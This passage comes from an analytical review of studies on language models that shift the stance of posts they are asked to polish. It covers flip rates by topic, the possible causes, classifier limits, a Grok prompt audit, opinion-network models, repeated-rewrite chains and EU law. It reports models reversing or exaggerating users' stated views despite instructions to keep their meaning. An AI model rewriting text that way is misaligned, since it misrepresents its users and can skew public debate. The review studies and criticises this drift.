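| Nuclear energy | 10.8% | 1.6% | 29.0% | 1.4% |
| Minimum wage | 8.2% | 1.2% | 27.0% | 2.1% |
| School uniforms | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.4% | 3.4% |
| Cloning | 4.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Death penalty | 1.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 23.1% |

On most topics, the models flipped posts on one side more often than posts on the other, so random error alone probably doesn't explain the flips. Cloning was an exception, with similar flip rates in both directions. GPT-5.6-luna flipped posts against gun control almost 40 times as often as posts in favor of it. On every topic, though, most of its rewrites stayed on the author's side.

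Examples in the paper's appendix show that some of these flips are real. One Twitter user asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider "a 60+ woman as president". Qwen3-32B's version asked whether readers were ready to "embrace the power of experience" and praised the resilience and wisdom of an older woman leading the nation. The score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. The model kept the topic and the question form, but the user would presumably have objected to the new version.

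Another user mocked a United Nations post about ice cracking in summer, calling it "SO ALARMING" and adding the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral-3-8B returned a sincere warning about thinning Arctic ice with the hashtag #ClimateAction, and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The model may simply have missed the sarcasm, but such errors can still shift views in one direction if one side is more sarcastic than the other. If people who reject climate change often do so by mocking those who accept it, a model that takes them literally will rewrite many of their posts to support the view they reject.

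The climate result also rests on less evidence than the others, because the dataset has only 361 labeled climate posts. The classifiers' accuracy on them was 92%, but their macro F1, a measure that gives both sides equal weight, was 0.80. A gap like that usually means one side has far fewer posts than the other.

### Drift and the model's own opinion

To test whether the drift follows the models' own views, the researchers asked each model to write a statement on each topic. They made each statement begin with words such as "Regarding atheism, I believe that", and scored it with the same classifiers. The correlation of 0.41 is between these scores and the drift for five models on the Twitter topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's opinion affects its editing even when it is told to preserve the author's meaning.

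A correlation of 0.41 means that differences in expressed opinion account for about 17% of the variation in drift. The result is statistically significant if each of the 30 combinations of model and topic counts as a separate observation. But the researchers report that models from different families expressed similar opinions and introduced similar drift, so five models that agree about feminism provide little more evidence than one. In the extreme case, there would be only six independent observations, one per topic, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant. The effective number of observations is somewhere between six and 30, so the link is less certain than it would be with 30 independent observations.

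Using the same classifiers for both measurements creates another problem. If the classifiers for a topic tend to score any fluent, polite prose as "in favor", they will overstate both the model's support for the topic and how far its edits shift posts toward support. If this tendency is stronger on some topics than on others, the two measurements will correlate even if the models' opinions don't affect their edits. Scoring the models' own statements by hand would remove this link.

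The models spoke well of atheism but tended to edit against it, which doesn't fit the leakage account. One user wrote that Jesus was not dead because "he wasn't real". Gemma-3-12B's version said that Jesus's story continues to inspire people and that his impact on history is undeniable, "whether you believe in his divinity or not". The score fell from 0.757 to 0.108. Llama-3.1-8B changed a short argument that God is impossible because miracles are into a post suggesting that calling miracles impossible limits God's power.

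A possible explanation is that models write politely in both settings. A polite statement about atheism describes it as a reasonable position that deserves respect. A polite rewrite of a tweet that mocks Christianity removes the mockery, which may be the whole argument of a one-sentence tweet. If so, the model is avoiding offense rather than acting on a hidden preference for religion, and whether this helps or hurts atheism depends on who might be offended.

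The exception also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-5.6-luna flipped the stance in 3.6% of its rewrites of tweets against atheism and only 1.5% for tweets in favor, the reverse of the usual pattern. Gpt-oss-20b was close to even, at 2.6% and 3.7%. The drift against atheism was strongest in some of the smaller models, such as Ministral-3-8B, so a user of a different model might not see it.

### A left-wing lean or a pull toward approval

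*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, lists gun control, marijuana legalization and feminism among the positions that the models' rewrites tilted toward, and atheism and the death penalty among those they tilted against. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) gives the same list. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that the tilts were consistent and that different systems leaned the same way. Apart from atheism, the publicized list looks like the platform of a left-of-center American party.

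None of these accounts addresses the drift in posts about the two politicians. Gemma-3-12B's rewrites drifted in favor of both Clinton and Trump, which partisan bias would not explain, since the two ran against each other. GPT-5.6-luna, gpt-oss-20b, Ministral-3-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and both Qwen models also flipped more posts to supporting Trump than to opposing him. Llama-3.1-8B flipped slightly more to opposing him, and Gemma-3-12B flipped just under 8% in each direction.

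The alternative explanation is that models tend to approve of whatever a post is about. People who ask for a more engaging post often want an upbeat one, and models may have learned to write that way. This tendency could look like a left-wing lean here, because "in favor" is the left-wing position in the United States on most of the 13 topics. It would also explain the drift toward Trump and nuclear energy, both of which American conservatives support more than liberals do.

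Of the 13 topics, Trump and the death penalty best distinguish a tendency toward approval from a left-wing lean, because the first would move posts in favor of both and the second would move them against both. The Trump results mostly fit a tendency toward approval. But every model in the Llama, GPT, Ministral and Qwen families flipped many more posts against the death penalty than in favor of it, which fits a left-wing lean instead.

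Both tendencies could be at work. If so, Clinton should gain more than Trump, because for her the two push in the same direction. Her net gain (flips in her favor minus flips against her) was in fact larger than his. It was 1.8 percentage points compared with 0.9 for GPT-5.6-luna, and 11.2 compared with 3.0 for Ministral-3-8B. But for Llama-3.1-70B the gains were almost equal, at 4.9 and 4.5, so any partisan component there was small. These comparisons are rough, because the posts about the two candidates may differ in tone and clarity.

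Politeness might explain more of the pattern than approval does. Tweets against feminism or against a candidate are often insulting, and removing the insult can remove the opposition. Supporting the death penalty means endorsing a killing, which is hard to express in a friendly way. Atheism also fits, since the insulting tweets about it tend to be the ones in favor. But politeness doesn't explain the minimum wage results well. An argument that higher wages reduce employment is not rude, yet Ministral-3-8B reversed the position in 27% of its rewrites of sentences against the minimum wage and 2% of its rewrites of those in favor. A left-wing lean or a tendency toward approval explains this better.

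More explicit wording is another possible cause. A Clinton supporter complained that Clinton and an adviser kept sending emails, but added that the emails had not lost her a vote. Qwen3-32B kept the joke but wrote "Can't wait to vote for you", which raised the score from 0.718 to 0.984. Another person worried about repeatedly being asked whether they were going to become a vicar. Gemma-3-27B wrote "half-convinced it's my destiny", and the score for atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061. Clearer wording alone should move scores on both sides toward the extremes, and these shifts should cancel in the average. It creates a net drift only when one side's posts start out vaguer and so have more room to become clear. The researchers balanced the number of posts on each side, but they did not match the posts for how clearly they expressed a stance.

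Existing data could help separate these explanations. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, labeled more than 4,000 tweets for both stance and sentiment, covering all the Twitter topics here except Trump. They point out that a positive tweet and a negative tweet can express the same stance. For example, someone can oppose abortion by attacking clinics or by celebrating a birth. If models mainly remove hostility, they should reverse the stance of the attack much more often than that of the celebration, whereas if they favor abortion rights, they should reverse both.

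A new experiment could test whether the models favor expressions of approval by stating one opinion on guns both as support for gun rights and as opposition to gun control. A left-wing lean should weaken both versions, while a tendency to favor approval should weaken only the opposition to gun control. Until someone runs such tests, the safest description of the result is that these models favor some positions over others when they edit, for reasons that are only partly political.

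### Whether the scores are fair to model prose

These results assume that the classifiers score a model's writing as accurately as a person's. To test whether the classifiers work across formats, the researchers scored abortion tweets using the averages from the web sentences, then scored the sentences using the averages from the tweets. Accuracy stayed about the same. But people wrote all of those texts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers are as accurate on polished model prose.

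The scores could change when only the tone of a tweet has changed. If most tweets against feminism in the dataset are sarcastic or crude, the "against" average will partly reflect sarcasm and crudeness. A rewrite that keeps the opposition but expresses it in calm, complete sentences will be less similar to that average, so its score will rise even though the view is the same. Instructing the embedding models to focus on stance should reduce this problem, but nobody has shown that it eliminates it.

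The classifiers also have no category for neutral texts. They compare every text with an average for each side, so a text that takes neither side still gets a score, which may be far from the middle. For example, the rewritten tweet about Jesus says that his story matters whether or not the reader believes in his divinity. That is close to neutral on whether God exists, but it scored 0.108, firmly against atheism. The tweet did lose its denial, so its position changed, but the score exaggerates the change. When Tsirtsis and colleagues tried to reuse the classifiers in a separate audit of Grok, they switched to a model judge because the classifiers could not handle Grok's many neutral statements. If many rewrites in the main experiment are also neutral, some of the flips in the table are really shifts toward neutrality.

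Several findings make it unlikely that measurement error explains the whole result. Drift moved in predictable directions when the researchers told Gemma-3-12B to hold conservative or liberal views, so the scores do respond to changes in model prose, although this doesn't show that a faithful rewrite would get the same score as its original. In the two abortion datasets, the web sentences are less slangy than the tweets, so an error caused by cleaning up slang should be smaller for the sentences. Yet GPT-5.6-luna's flips toward "in favor" were more common for the sentences (18.6%) than for the tweets (5.6%). The comparison is imperfect because the tasks differ, but Twitter's style is unlikely to explain a result that is larger for the web sentences.

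An inexpensive study could have people read a few hundred rewrites without knowing which texts came from a model. Their judgments would show how often an apparent flip is real and how often the new text is neutral. Having human editors polish the same tweets under the same instruction would help even more. If their versions also became more favorable to feminism, either careful editing causes some of the drift or the classifiers misread edited prose, and only the difference between the human and model versions could be attributed to the model. The researchers name studies with human participants as a next step.

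### Larger and newer models

Larger models did not reliably drift less than smaller ones. Llama-3.1-70B flipped 41.7% of its rewrites of tweets against feminism, compared with 51.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, but it flipped slightly more sentences against marijuana legalization. Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B on feminism (35.7% versus 30.0%) and climate change (28.6% versus 21.5%), but better on gun control.

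GPT-5.6-luna had lower flip rates than most of the other models. This may be because stronger models preserve views better, but it is only one model, and it differs from the rest in its developer's training methods as well as in ability. Gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from the same company, had a slightly lower flip rate than GPT-5.6-luna for tweets against feminism (17.0%) and a much higher one for sentences against gun control (37.1%). Its many refusals may partly explain the low figure for feminism, if the tweets it refused to edit were the most hostile ones.

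Liu and colleagues provide related evidence on another recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.4. In their experiment, a model expands an assigned stance into an argument, and the stance is then inferred from that argument. The model has no human-written text to preserve, so the results cannot confirm or refute the findings on edited tweets. A direct replication would give current models the same tweets and instruction, and add human readers to check the scores.

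## Platform instructions and the effect of many small changes

When someone presses a button to improve a post, the platform supplies most of the instruction through its system prompt, which users rarely see. LinkedIn offered such a button for more than two years before discontinuing it. If the wording of a system prompt affects how a post's views shift, a platform can change the direction of that shift for all its users by editing a sentence. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested for this effect by telling a model which political views to hold while it rewrote tweets, and by removing lines one at a time from the instructions that X gives its assistant, Grok.

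### Rewriting with an assigned ideology

For the first test, the researchers repeated their tweet experiment with Gemma-3-12B and added a short sentence before the usual system prompt. Three prompts used conservative sentences, ranging from "You lean conservative" to "You strongly support conservative views", and three used liberal equivalents. A seventh had no added sentence. All seven included the instruction to keep the user's meaning.

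Without a prefix, rewriting shifted tweets about abortion in favor of it. This shift weakened and then reversed as the prefix became more conservative. More liberal prefixes made rewrites more favorable to Hillary Clinton and less favorable to Donald Trump.

Tsirtsis and colleagues present this as a check on their scoring method, but it also bears on whether a model's views affect its editing. The correlation of 0.41 between the models' opinions and their drift could have other causes, but in this test the researchers changed the assigned view themselves and the drift changed with it. However, assigned views may not work the same way as a model's default views. A model might treat "You strongly support conservative views" as a request to slant the posts, in which case the result would show only that it follows instructions.

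The test shows that prefixes can steer the drift, but it does not identify a neutral setting. Without a prefix, the rewrites drifted on all six topics. A mildly conservative prefix might bring the average drift on abortion to zero, but it would not do the same for both Clinton and Trump, because the rewrites without a prefix favored both politicians. A conservative prefix reduces the drift toward Clinton and increases the drift toward Trump, and a liberal prefix does the opposite, so no prefix on the liberal-conservative scale removes both. An average of zero could also hide moderation, in which views on both sides shift toward the middle. The test did not include a prefix instructing the model to avoid taking sides.

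### The audit of "Explain this post"

The second test used an instruction that a platform had deployed. In X's "Explain this post" feature, Grok gives background to someone else's post in short bullet points, using a prompt that X has published. Tsirtsis and colleagues took abortion tweets from their earlier dataset that were still online, kept one per account, and balanced them to get 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They sent each post to Grok 4.1 Fast five times with X's prompt, and Grok returned three claims each time, for a total of 1,170. GPT-5.4 then labeled each claim as in favor of abortion, against it, or neutral.

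When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported its stance, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarize the difference in two numbers:

support bias = share of pro-life claims for pro-life posts − share of pro-choice claims for pro-choice posts

opposition bias = share of pro-life claims for pro-choice posts − share of pro-choice claims for pro-life posts.

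A system that treated both sides alike would score zero on both support bias and opposition bias. The estimated support bias, adjusted for repeated claims about the same post, was 0.24, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The opposition bias was 0.04. Grok seldom contradicted the post it was explaining, but it supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones.

The support bias alone does not show that Grok leans pro-life, because the two sets of posts may differ in other ways. For example, the pro-life posts may have made more factual claims for Grok to support. The next step avoids this problem by giving Grok the same posts under different instructions.

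X's prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good response, and the researchers left them out one at a time. Including the first, which asks for directly relevant context, produced more neutral claims, while including the fourth, which asks for scientific evidence, produced fewer. The third reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang that praises an opinion held regardless of who dislikes it.) Including this guideline produced more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones. It accounted for 0.20 of the support bias, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.28, and was the only guideline that significantly increased either bias. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant, though a small bias could go undetected in a sample of 78 posts.

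One plausible explanation is that Grok treats support for abortion rights as the mainstream narrative and therefore looks for facts on the other side. The researchers removed the whole sentence, so the experiment cannot show which words matter. "Based" might matter as much as "challenging mainstream narratives". The request to "remain objective" in the same sentence did not cancel the effect.

A claim can be accurate and still be labeled as support for abortion. The labeling examples that the researchers gave GPT-5.4 include plain statistics. One of them, labeled as in favor of abortion, is that giving birth carries about 14 times the risk of death that an abortion does. The audit therefore measures which claims Grok selects, not whether they are true. The posts also date from 2016 and cover only one topic.

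Adding context to a post is different from restating it, because readers of "Explain this post" can still see the original. If Grok added statistics about the children of divorced parents below the churchgoer's statement that divorce is wrong, it might give readers a reason she never offered, but it would not remove her own reason, as a restatement can. The audit is therefore good evidence that one line in a platform's prompt can give a system a political lean, but it does not show that the same line would cause drift in rewritten posts.

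### A model of opinions in a network

A shift of 0.05 in one post may make little difference to its readers. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out what could happen if a system shifted many people's posts in the same direction while those people also influenced one another. Their model extends a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990.

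In the original model, each person starts with an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favor). In every round, she forms a new opinion by mixing her initial one with the average opinion of the people who influence her. Her stubbornness is the weight she gives to her initial opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues add an AI system that edits what people post. She reads the edited version of a friend's opinion, takes it as what the friend thinks, and moves toward it. The system also edits her next post, so her friends see an opinion it has affected twice.

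The simplest version of the edit is a straight line:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v.

Here *x* is the author's opinion and *f*(*x*) is the opinion that readers see. The number *m*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the author's opinion, and *v* is the opinion that the system treats as neutral. A text that already expresses *v* stays the same, and every other text moves toward it. If *m* is 0.8 and *v* is 0.7, a text at 0.20 becomes 0.30 and a text at 0.90 becomes 0.86. Strong supporters and opponents both sound milder, but the opponents' texts change more. The researchers compare the system to an invisible neighbor who influences everyone and never changes opinion.

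Suppose that the average initial opinion is 0.45, slightly against, and that everyone's stubbornness is 0.3. Editing everyone's initial opinion once would shift the average by

(1 − m)(v − average) = 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05.

The long-run shift is this number multiplied by a factor that depends on stubbornness, written λ:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) = 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 1.59.

The result is about 0.08. The average opinion rises to 0.485 after one round, 0.505 after two and 0.516 after three, then settles just below 0.53. Without the system it would have stayed at 0.45, so in this example the average moves from slightly against to slightly in favor.

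Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on. The average initial opinion is 0.45 in every row.

| Case | *m* | *v* | Stubbornness | One-off shift | Factor | Long-run shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.050 | 1.59 | 0.080 |
| More stubborn people | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| Less stubborn people | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 3.21 | 0.161 |
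| Much lighter editing | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 2.23 | 0.011 |
| Neutral point in the middle | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.016 |

The network does not always amplify the shift. In the second row, people hold on to their initial opinions firmly enough that the long-run shift is smaller than the one-off shift. The fourth row has a larger factor than the first but a much smaller effect, because the one-off shift being multiplied is smaller. In the last row, the system favors neither side but still raises the average, because it pulls everyone toward 0.5 and the average starts below that. A shift in average opinion would therefore not prove that a system has a political lean.

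The formula for the long-run shift assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the system edits everyone's posts, and that each person has the same total influence on others. The last condition rules out celebrities with millions of followers. The model also assumes that people average the opinions they read, take edited posts at face value even when they sound like AI, and never reject an edit that misses the point.

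### What the simulations add

Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped some of these assumptions in simulations that used real social networks and invented opinions. The largest set of results uses about 81,000 Twitter accounts and 1.8 million follower links. In the main setup, 40% of users lean in favor and 60% lean against, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. A randomly chosen share of users have all their posts edited. Instead of a straight line, the researchers model the edit with a curve fitted to Gemma-3-12B's rewrites.

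The simulated average opinion on abortion stayed on the "against" side when nobody used the system and rose as more people used it. Across topics, average opinion generally moved in the direction of the model's drift. The researchers then kept the share of users whose posts were edited at 60% and varied people's stubbornness and the initial split of opinion. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn and the system favored the smaller of two almost equal sides. The long-run shift was at most 8.9 times the average one-off shift.

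That figure comes from the most extreme combination of settings. In the straight-line formula, the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, where λ is stubbornness. This limit is about 2.3 when stubbornness is 0.3, and reaching 8.9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The formula is only a rough guide to the simulations, which use curved edits and uneven networks, but it suggests that such a large ratio depends on people who barely hold on to their initial views. Because the figure is a ratio, the resulting shift can also still be small if the original shift was very small.

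Another weakness of the curves is that they come from the classifier scores in the rewriting experiment, which can rise when a supporter's post becomes clearer without expressing stronger support. The simulation treats any such rise as a more favorable opinion that spreads to other people.

In another version, people become less stubborn when others disagree with them, and those with stronger opinions use the system less. The researchers report that the average opinion moved further toward the system's side when disagreement reduced stubbornness less and strong opinions reduced use more. This is surprising because, according to their equations, both changes should reduce the system's influence. The researchers do not explain the result.

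These results come from a model, not from observed changes in public opinion. They show that small edits could add up if people respond to posts as the model assumes. The researchers suggest testing that assumption with a large study of users on a real platform.

### Rewriting the same text many times

In the network model, people's initial opinions keep pulling them back, but nothing pulls a text back to its original version as it passes through a series of language models. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of process, in which each step receives only a fixed prompt and the previous output. If a rewrite drops a reason or a caveat, the next step can't recover it from the original.

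Under the straight-line formula, if each rewrite has an *m* of 0.8 and a *v* of 0.7, the churchgoer's statement about divorce would go from 0.05 to 0.18 after one rewrite and cross the midpoint on the sixth. Actual rewrites may not follow this pattern, since a model might make a large change the first time and almost none afterward.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3. They started with 20 human-written texts and gave the models one of three tasks: to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to take inspiration from it, or to continue it. At each step, they measured the text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length.

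They looked for attractors, which are values that texts move toward from many different starting points. To find them, they fitted a line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one. The line's slope corresponds to *m*, but over 50 steps instead of one, and the attractor's position corresponds to *v*. A slope near 1 means texts keep their differences, and a slope near 0 means they all end up in about the same place.

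Rephrasing had the weakest attractors and continuing a text had the strongest, so an instruction to keep the meaning seems to limit the change. Under that instruction, the spread of positivity among the texts changed little. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four properties and quickly fell to almost zero. Results after one step did not reliably predict later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

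Perez and colleagues measured toxicity but not stance, so their results do not show whether repeated rewriting moves texts toward one side of an issue. The fall in toxicity is still relevant, because removing insults could weaken whichever side is ruder. Scoring stance in the same kind of chain, with texts from both sides, would directly test whether rewriting favors one side.

In a newer experiment with a looser task, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026, *Lost Before Translation*) passed texts through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each time asking it to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. They tracked 26 details, such as names, figures and quotations, in a short news article about library renovations. On average, about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. Texts that began with different levels of certainty and emotion converged on moderate confidence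 and muted feeling. Morally charged negative emotions faded most. When a text contained competing political arguments, the stronger ones survived and weaker but valid ones disappeared.

Asking a model for the important parts allows it to omit others, so these losses are not failures to follow the instruction. The changes in tone also look more like moderation than drift in one direction. But a moral protest may lose much of its force without its anger, and readers might not notice the loss. People who read the texts produced after 100 steps found them more credible and polished than the originals, even though they remembered fewer facts from them.

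Prompting may reduce the cumulative effect of small changes. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* that distortion built up when models translated a text repeatedly, but that some prompts reduced it. They measured distortion of information in general, not changes in moral or political views.

### Whether EU law covers these changes

Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the biases they found are problematic but legal in the European Union. They wrongly describe the EU's AI Act as "not yet in force". It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The transparency rules in Article 50 apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The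 main duties for one group of high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The correct dates do not change the conclusion much, because the researchers' main objection is about what the Act covers. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for shifts in users' opinions. Developers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, and the researchers doubt that biased editing would count as one. The high-risk category includes systems intended to influence votes, but that is not the stated purpose of a button that improves posts.

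Article 50 comes closer, since it requires disclosure when an AI system has generated or altered a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Whoever used the system must make the disclosure, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission also excludes personal, non-professional use and platforms that only host other people's content, so neither someone who polishes their own political post with AI at home nor the platform that hosts it has to disclose this.

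"Explain this post" is a harder case because X wrote the instructions and decides what Grok is for. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, X appears to be doing more than hosting. It is less clear whether an explanation a user requests counts as a text published to inform the public.

Another part of Article 50 requires providers to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or AI-altered text, though the professional association IAPP notes that the Omnibus delayed the watermarking deadline. Systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning are exempt. Evidence of drift could affect whether a tool qualifies for this exemption, because a tool that turns a post against gun control into one in favor has altered its meaning. A provider might still argue that polishing a post is standard editing. Readers would also learn from a mark only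 that AI was involved, not that the author's view had changed.

The Digital Services Act, a separate law, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. This duty does not seem to depend on a post being false or illegal, so the Act may be the best fit for gradual shifts in opinion. According to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office authority over AI systems built into very large platforms, which affects who supervises a feature like Grok's. But Tsirtsis and colleagues say further research is needed to establish that biased edits cause the kind of harm the Digital Services Act covers. Their network model cannot provide that evidence, because it assumes that edited posts change what readers think.

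## Passing a stance through a model and reading it back

The network model assumes that people read edited posts themselves. If they instead ask a model what a post argues, the author's view passes through a model twice. Liu and colleagues tested this by having a model write an argument for an assigned stance, then having the same model infer the stance from that argument in a separate call. The stronger models usually preserved extreme views but often turned moderate views into extreme ones. It is harder to tell whether the models also pull views toward their own, because the researchers did not ask them for their own positions.

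### How the experiment works

The propositions come from a list of debate topics that IBM used to evaluate Project Debater, a system that argued against human debaters. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used speeches from the same collection to test language models as judges, and its sample topics include "We should abandon social media" and "We should further exploit genetic engineering". Liu and colleagues took only the topics. They used 112 of the 114 and kept the other two for worked examples in one of their remedies.

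The first prompt lists five options (agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree, disagree strongly) and gives the model a proposition and the letter of one option. It asks for an argument of at most 100 words that fits the option without quoting or naming it. The second prompt, given without the first, shows the proposition and the argument and asks which of the five stances the argument takes. The researchers tested nine models and repeated this 100 times for every stance on every proposition, producing 56,000 arguments per model.

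The results for one proposition fill a table with five rows and five columns, called a transition matrix. Each row is an assigned stance and each column is an inferred one. The entry T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that an argument written for stance *i* comes back as stance *j*, so each row adds up to 1. If every stance survived, the diagonal entries would all be 1 and the rest 0. The stance preservation rate is the average of the diagonal entries over all propositions:

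stance preservation rate = average over propositions of (T₁₁ + T₂₂ + T₃₃ + T₄₄ + T₅₅) / 5.

For GPT-5.4, the five diagonal averages, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", give

(0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593.

Picking an option at random would score 0.2. With the standard prompts, no model scored above 0.7.

The rate gives all five stances equal weight, but real opinions are rarely spread evenly. If 10% of people held each extreme view, 30% held each moderate view and 20% were neutral, GPT-5.4 would preserve only 42% of their stances.

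### What happened to the stances

In the table below, polarization means that "agree" came back as "agree strongly" or "disagree" as "disagree strongly". The last column adds up the published figures for preserved stances, meaning those that stayed on the same side, at any strength, or stayed neutral.

| Model | Stance preservation rate | Polarization | Flipping | Deviation from neutrality | Same side or still neutral |
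|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.686 | 0.244 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.683 | 0.191 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.888 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.673 | 0.122 | 0.078 | 0.065 | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.593 | 0.328 | 0.018 | 0.059 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.570 | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 0.545 | 0.216 | 0.052 | 0.120 | 0.826 |
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.519 | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.725 |
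| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.112 | 0.773 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.438 | 0.158 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.683 |

These figures are shares of all the arguments, including those that could not drift in the way described. Only two of the five stances can polarize, so polarization cannot exceed 0.4. GPT-5.4 came close, turning 77.7% of "agree" arguments and 86.3% of "disagree" arguments into strong ones. Its score of 0.059 for deviation from neutrality means that 29.7% of the neutral arguments took a side after the model restated them.

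GPT-5.4 ranks fourth on the stance preservation rate but second on keeping a stance on the same side, so the ranking depends heavily on how much weight a change in strength gets. Most writers would mind a reversal of their view much more than an exaggeration of it. By that standard, GPT-3.5-turbo and gemma-3n-E4B are clearly the worst of the nine models, since reversal was their most common kind of drift.

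Liu and colleagues suggest extending the experiment to chains of several models. GPT-5.4 almost always preserves extreme stances but rarely preserves moderate ones, so repeated passes should gradually empty the middle of the scale. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's 100-step chains, texts instead converged on moderate confidence. The results may differ because their chains passed on the text, including any surviving hedges, while a chain based on this experiment would pass on only a label for the next call to argue from.

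### Why moderate views fare worst

Someone who thinks divorce is usually a mistake might give the same reasons as someone who thinks it is always wrong. A writer who has to argue for the milder view in 100 words may use them all on the reasons and leave out the qualification "usually". A reader can fairly take the resulting one-sided text as strong disagreement with divorce.

The prompt makes this polarization more likely because it does not explain how "agree" differs from "agree strongly" and forbids the model from naming the option, even though naming it would be the easiest way to signal a mild view. People given the same instructions might also write arguments that sound stronger than the assigned stance. The experiment includes no human-written arguments, so it cannot show how much of the polarization is specific to models.

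Liu and colleagues point out that all nine models polarized stances more often than they moderated them. If the models were merely bad at judging strength, they should err in both directions about equally, so random error cannot be the whole explanation. The models could still be leaving out qualifications, as described above, since that only makes a text sound stronger.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human essays on public debates with essays by models that were not given a stance to defend. On questions with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong position, and 63.4% of the models' essays did. The polarization that appears when a stance is passed through a model and read back may therefore come from the assignment to argue for one side, or from how models read the resulting text, rather than from a general preference for strong views.

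People also have trouble with the middle of such scales. When three annotators rated the same 200 answers for Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, pairs of them gave the same stance score only 54.5% of the time, but they were within one point of each other 90.6% of the time. In *USDC* (2024), a dataset of stances in long online conversations, people and models agreed closely on "strongly against" but often differed on "somewhat against". In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), a person and a model judge labeled 150 answers, many of them chosen because two model judges had disagreed about them. The person and the model judge chose opposite sides in only seven cases, and their other disagreements were about strength or neutrality. It is therefore unrealistic to expect a stance to stay in exactly the same one of five categories. A better standard would be how often a second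 person recovers the stance that a first person set out to express.

A high score on a moderate stance can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B recovered "agree" 76.8% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.4, but "agree strongly" only 36.8% of the time. It recovered "disagree strongly" 88.7% of the time but "disagree" only 10.4%. The model may tend to choose the mild label for support and the strong label for opposition. If so, its high score on "agree" mostly reflects that tendency, not how well it read the arguments.

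### Human readers and "The use of AI should be abandoned"

The stance preservation rate does not show whether a stance changed when the model wrote the argument or when it read it back. Liu and colleagues therefore asked nine people to label the stance of 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each assigned stance. The annotators worked without AI and did not know the assigned stances. The researchers compared the annotators' most common label for each argument with the assigned stance, and with the most common of nine labels that GPT-5.4 gave the same argument.

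| Assigned stance | Arguments where the human majority differed from the assigned stance | Arguments where GPT-5.4 differed from the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agree | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Neutral | 5 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Disagree | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

All 20 arguments meant to support "agree" flipped during writing, and the human majority labeled every one "disagree". One opens with "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully," then lists medical and economic benefits and recommends rules on privacy, bias and accountability. An argument that GPT-5.4 wrote for "disagree" is nearly the same, so the model produced arguments for keeping and regulating AI under both assignments.

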